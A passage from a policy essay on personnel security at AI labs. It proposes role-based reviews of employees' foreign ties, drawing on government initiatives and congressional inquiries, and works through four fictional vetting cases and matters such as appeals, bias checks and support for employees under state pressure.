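Grading limits how many people have to discuss their families with a security team. If 500 of a lab's 5,000 employees need a contacts review and another 30 need a full review, the other 4,470 never have to. Some companies already restrict access by job more than by rank. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need approval to enter the building that houses its Superintelligence Lab, according to a Financial Times report cited by Constantin.

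Khawam and Schnabel wrote mainly about foreign persons because export law is about them. Reviewing only foreign staff would miss people like Twitter's Ahmad Abouammo, so a lab should give everyone in the same job the same review.

### What the government has offered

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, gave the secretaries of defense and energy, the director of national intelligence and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies". The partnerships are meant to protect advanced AI and "may include" help with vetting personnel. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* notes that the effort is voluntary. The agencies could meet the deadline without vetting anyone, for example by sharing threat intelligence or helping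 secure data centers.

The FBI's director received the memorandum but is not among the officials assigned to build the partnerships. This is strange, because the FBI is often the agency most likely to know that a foreign intelligence service is interested in an engineer in California.

The 120 days ended on October 3, 2026. Around then, President Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force" that will reach out to AI companies, among others, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026). It is unclear whether any lab has received vetting help since the memorandum, or on what terms.

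The memorandum also has no provision on who would hold the vetting data. Khawam and Schnabel would leave counterintelligence information with the government, but someone still has to store the employees' own answers. The government's record is not reassuring, since the Office of Personnel Management disclosed in 2015 that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people. US officials suspected China. A lab's file would be smaller, but a foreign intelligence service could use it to identify employees whose parents it could pressure.

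A lab can reduce that danger by writing down less. For a contacts review, "both parents in mainland China, retired" is enough, without names or addresses. The lab can keep the fuller files away from its personnel department, let only a few people open them, and delete them after an employee leaves.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argued in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum pays only "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. EPIC was objecting to the government's own use of AI, not to vetting at labs. But the memorandum creates no rights enforceable in court, so an employee could not use it to challenge a mistaken recommendation.

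### Other proposals in Congress

In April 2026, Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks sent identical letters to nine AI and technology companies. Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026) reports that the senators were worried about employees with ties to China and wanted answers by May 20 to nine questions, including how each company vets its personnel. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley, Banks Press American AI Companies on Chinese Espionage Safeguards* adds that they asked how companies would notify the government of a threat.

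Banks has also worked on language in the annual defense bill that would require AI companies with government contracts to report potential insider threats, according to Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*. This could backfire if "potential" covers anyone with parents in China, because an employee who expected her employer to report her to the government would have a good reason not to mention her parents.

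A bill from Senators Todd Young and Mark Kelly would instead have the NSA write a security guide for AI. According to PYMNTS, it would cover protecting model weights, controlling network access and reducing insider threats. The guide would help a lab build better controls, but the lab would still have to make the decisions about individuals.

### Seven questions for everyone in a role

The earlier cases suggest what a lab should ask everyone whose job needs a contacts review or a full one.

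| Question | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Where do you live, and where will you work? | Chinese officers could visit Zoom's Xinjiang Jin at any time |
| Do close relatives or dependants live where a foreign state could detain them or stop their income? | Chinese police threatened Ismayil Osman's brother to make Osman inform on others |
| Do you own anything abroad that you couldn't afford to lose? | A state can freeze an account or seize a flat |
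| Do you owe a foreign state service, money or secrecy? | The state may be able to enforce the debt against you or your family |
| Do you have outside jobs, companies or investments, or have you received large gifts? | Linwei Ding ran a startup in China while he worked at Google |
| Where have you traveled in the past three years, and where do you plan to go? | A state can detain a visitor or stop them from leaving |
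| Has anyone shown unusual interest in your work, or asked your relatives about it? | Often only the employee can know |

The question about debts to a state covers scholarships as well as salaries. China's state scholarship program, for example, has required students to return home for two years and to name guarantors, usually relatives, who must pay if the student doesn't return. A student who signed such a contract may have given the state a financial claim against a relative.

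The questions don't cover citizenship, which the lab learns separately for its export check. The employee's answers are usually enough for a contacts review. In a full review, the lab also checks them against company registers, published biographies and references.

The four employees below are fictional. Each wants to join a 30-person team that runs the machines holding a lab's model weights, so each needs a full review. The team can work with the weights only from guarded rooms in California, and a second person, chosen at random, must approve every operation.

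### Mark, who hid a business

Mark was born in Ohio and already works with the lab's unreleased models. When asked, he said he had no outside interests, but Hong Kong's company register lists him as owning 40 percent of an AI consultancy. The consultancy's main customer is a state-owned company in Shenzhen.

The lab should refuse him the job and suspend his existing access while it investigates. The business alone might not have ruled him out. If he had declared it, the lab could have asked him to sell his share first. But he is making money from a foreign state's company, and he appears to have lied about it. Before anyone questions him, the lab should save his access logs and decide whether to call the FBI, to avoid repeating Twitter's mistake with Ali Alzabarah.

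Mark can appeal, and he should see the register entry. The shareholder might be another man with the same name, or Mark might have sold his share before he joined the lab. He stays on paid leave until the appeal is over.

The lab was also lucky. If Mark had put the shares in a cousin's name, it would probably have found nothing.

### Yan, whose parents live in Shenzhen

Yan is a Chinese citizen who has lived in California for seven years on work visas. Her parents are retired teachers who own their flat and live on state pensions. She calls them every week and visits every New Year. She declared all of this. She has no outside work and no contract with the Chinese state.

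The lab should approve Yan's access to the weights, provided that the second approval works and nobody can override it alone. Otherwise she should keep working with unreleased models, without that access, until the lab fixes the problem. An Ohio-born colleague whose parents-in-law live in Shenzhen should get the same answer. When Yan makes a request, the system should choose an approver who isn't exposed to the same state. She can appeal against any condition that the lab doesn't apply to the rest of the team.

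This is the most debatable of the four decisions, and a US clearance judge would probably refuse her. The lab can be more lenient because its system is designed so that she can't take the weights without help. The case for refusing her is that there are only 30 such jobs, so the lab would lose little by giving this one to someone else, and that there is no public evidence of how often such controls stop a determined insider. A lab whose controls are new or untested would be right to refuse her.

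Export law separately bars her from tests designed to elicit weapons information from a model. Her file should record this as a legal requirement, so that a later manager doesn't mistake it for doubt about her.

### Samir, whose sister works in a ministry

Samir was born in Cairo and became a US citizen in 2016. His sister works for Egypt's communications ministry, but she buys equipment for rural phone networks, which makes the connection less worrying. Last year one of her managers invited Samir to speak at a conference, with all expenses paid. He declined, and he mentioned the invitation in the review.

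He should get the job, but stay out of the lab's dealings with the Egyptian government. He should also tell the lab if his sister changes jobs or the ministry contacts him again. Officials could reach him easily through her, and they could damage her career if he disappointed them. But she has no role in security and has never asked about his work. If she joined an intelligence agency, the lab should move him to work that doesn't involve the weights while it reviews his case.

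On appeal, Samir could argue that the restriction on Egyptian business is excessive, and his argument would have merit if the ministry had sent the same invitation to 50 engineers.

### Kate, who works in Sydney

Kate is an Australian engineer who wants to do the job from the lab's Sydney office. Her answers raise no concern, but she can't have access to the weights there. To give her access, the lab would have to open a second guarded room in Sydney, which would put both Kate and the weights within reach of Australia's computer-access warrants.

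There is no reason to think that Australia wants the weights. But an American in the same office would also be turned down, and Kate could have the job if she moved to California. Until then, she can use unreleased models through a program that returns only their output. If she ever receives an order, the lab should pay for an Australian lawyer to advise her. She could also appeal by proposing to split the job so that her part doesn't need the weights, and the lab might well agree.

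The table compares these decisions with two nationality rules.

| Person | Decision after a full review | Bar on citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea | Bar on all foreign persons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | Refused | Allowed | Allowed |
| Yan | Approved, with conditions | Refused | Refused |
| Samir | Approved, but kept out of Egyptian business | Allowed | Allowed |
| Kate | Approved only in California | Allowed, even in Sydney | Refused, even in California |

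Both nationality rules would let Mark in, and neither would give the lab a reason to ask Samir about the invitation. But these employees are hypothetical, and cases like theirs are easy to invent. At a real lab, most employees born in the United States would pass both nationality rules and a full review, and nobody knows how often the rules and the review would give different results.

### Appeals inside a lab

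The lab should give the employee its reasons in writing so that she can contest the decision, and someone outside the security team should decide the appeal. This could be a panel that includes an engineer from another team, an employment lawyer and an outsider who has handled clearance cases. The appeal should take no more than about a month, much less than a disputed clearance case, and the employee should keep her pay and title during it.

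Government advice makes this harder, because the lab can't explain a recommendation if it never learns the reasons. The UK Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Home Office v Tariq* (2011). It allowed an employment tribunal to hear secret evidence about an immigration officer who had lost his clearance after police arrested two of his relatives. He couldn't see the evidence, but a security-cleared lawyer could challenge it on his behalf. American agencies could offer lab employees a similar arrangement.

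An employee who loses an appeal still has her skills and may take them elsewhere. The Federation of American Scientists similarly warns that researchers refused federal grants over their affiliations may look for money elsewhere, in rare cases from hostile governments. Offering the employee good work that doesn't involve the weights is therefore kind and also helps protect security.

### How the assessment could fail

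Questions about relatives abroad can turn into a nationality test. Suppose 30 Chinese citizens apply for a job and 27 of them have a parent in China. A bar on Chinese citizens would exclude all 30, and a rule against having parents in China would exclude 27, which is barely an improvement. This is a decisive objection to any automatic refusal. It is a weaker objection to conditions like Yan's, though a reviewer who is uneasy about China can still find excuses to refuse people. A lab can check for this by giving reviewers pairs of invented files that differ only in the applicant's name and birthplace. Reviewers should be allowed to decide differently when the parents live in Madrid instead of Shenzhen, but they should have to explain why.

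The assessment may also punish people for being honest. Suppose a lab refuses access to half of the people who disclose that they have parents in China, and catches and fires one in ten of those who hide it. For someone who cares only about her career, lying is the better choice unless being fired is more than five times as bad as being refused access. If the lab refuses only one in 20 of those who disclose, honesty is better as long as being fired is more than half as bad as being refused. Lenient decisions are therefore fairer and also give the lab better information.

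The questions are not much use against a trained agent, who will have ordinary answers ready, or against someone with no foreign ties, whom a patient state can still recruit. Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer accused of bugging OpenAI, might well have passed. Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues (2026) report in *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* that he had worked at Meta and talked about his career on a podcast. A reviewer would have asked about his part-time post at an investment fund and could reasonably have accepted his answer.

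Foreign ties may have been the wrong thing to look for. Kommersant's *WSJ* (2026), relaying The Wall Street Journal, reports that the FBI accepts that the arrested OpenAI employee may not have been acting for the Saudi authorities. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026) reports that OpenAI has no indication that he improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data. This could be because its controls worked or because he never tried. Researchers quoted in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) concluded that AI companies need tighter controls on what employees can reach.

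Pressure can also begin after a person is hired, so the lab should repeat the questions every year and ask employees to report important changes, such as a parent moving back to China. If the lab also uses AI to watch for signs of trouble between these reviews, a person should still decide who loses access. The Pentagon is turning to AI to check the Chinese ties of professors it funds, and *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties* (Sternstein, 2026) reports warnings that such systems can misinterpret research partnerships and so miss real espionage. David Cattler, who led the agency that vets people for US clearances until September 2025, told Marine Corps Times that these tools help find patterns but that human analysts have to assess context and intent.

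### Help for employees under pressure

If two officers visit Yan's parents, she needs to be able to tell the lab without risking her job. The people who take her report should not also decide her access. The lab can add temporary safeguards, such as a second approver, but should promise that a report will never be the sole reason for removing her. Because Chinese law may forbid her to discuss the visit, the lab should pay for a lawyer who works only for her and whom she can talk to first. The lab can't promise complete secrecy, since a court could demand its notes and the lab would have to act if she had already handed something over.

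Employees also have to believe that someone will act on what they report. Staff at OpenAI had raised security concerns for years, and AsiaOne reports that some former employees were not surprised when the company found the recorder.

Travel rules should apply to everyone on the team and to every destination. Before a trip abroad, the lab switches off the traveler's access to sensitive systems, so she can truthfully tell an officer that she can't log in. The lab also lends her a laptop with nothing confidential on it, and she agrees on a time to check in with a colleague. If a state stops her from leaving, the lab keeps paying her and hires a local lawyer. When she returns, someone asks her how the trip went before switching her access back on. The lab shouldn't forbid visits to parents, because some people would go anyway, and an officer who learned of a secret trip could threaten to reveal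 it.

Her visa is another source of pressure. An engineer on an H-1B, the main US visa for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days after losing her job to find another sponsor, change her immigration status or leave. If a lab fires her for reporting an approach, she may have to return to the country whose officers approached her. The lab can reduce this risk by sponsoring her for a green card early, though Chinese citizens often wait years for one.

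Dwoskin and colleagues report that in April 2026 Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI's national security team called for an "accelerated pathway to citizenship" for foreign AI workers. US citizenship would not by itself protect Yan's parents, but citizens can sponsor their parents for green cards, and people on work visas can't. If her parents moved to California, Chinese officers could no longer visit them at home, though many retired couples would rather stay near their friends.
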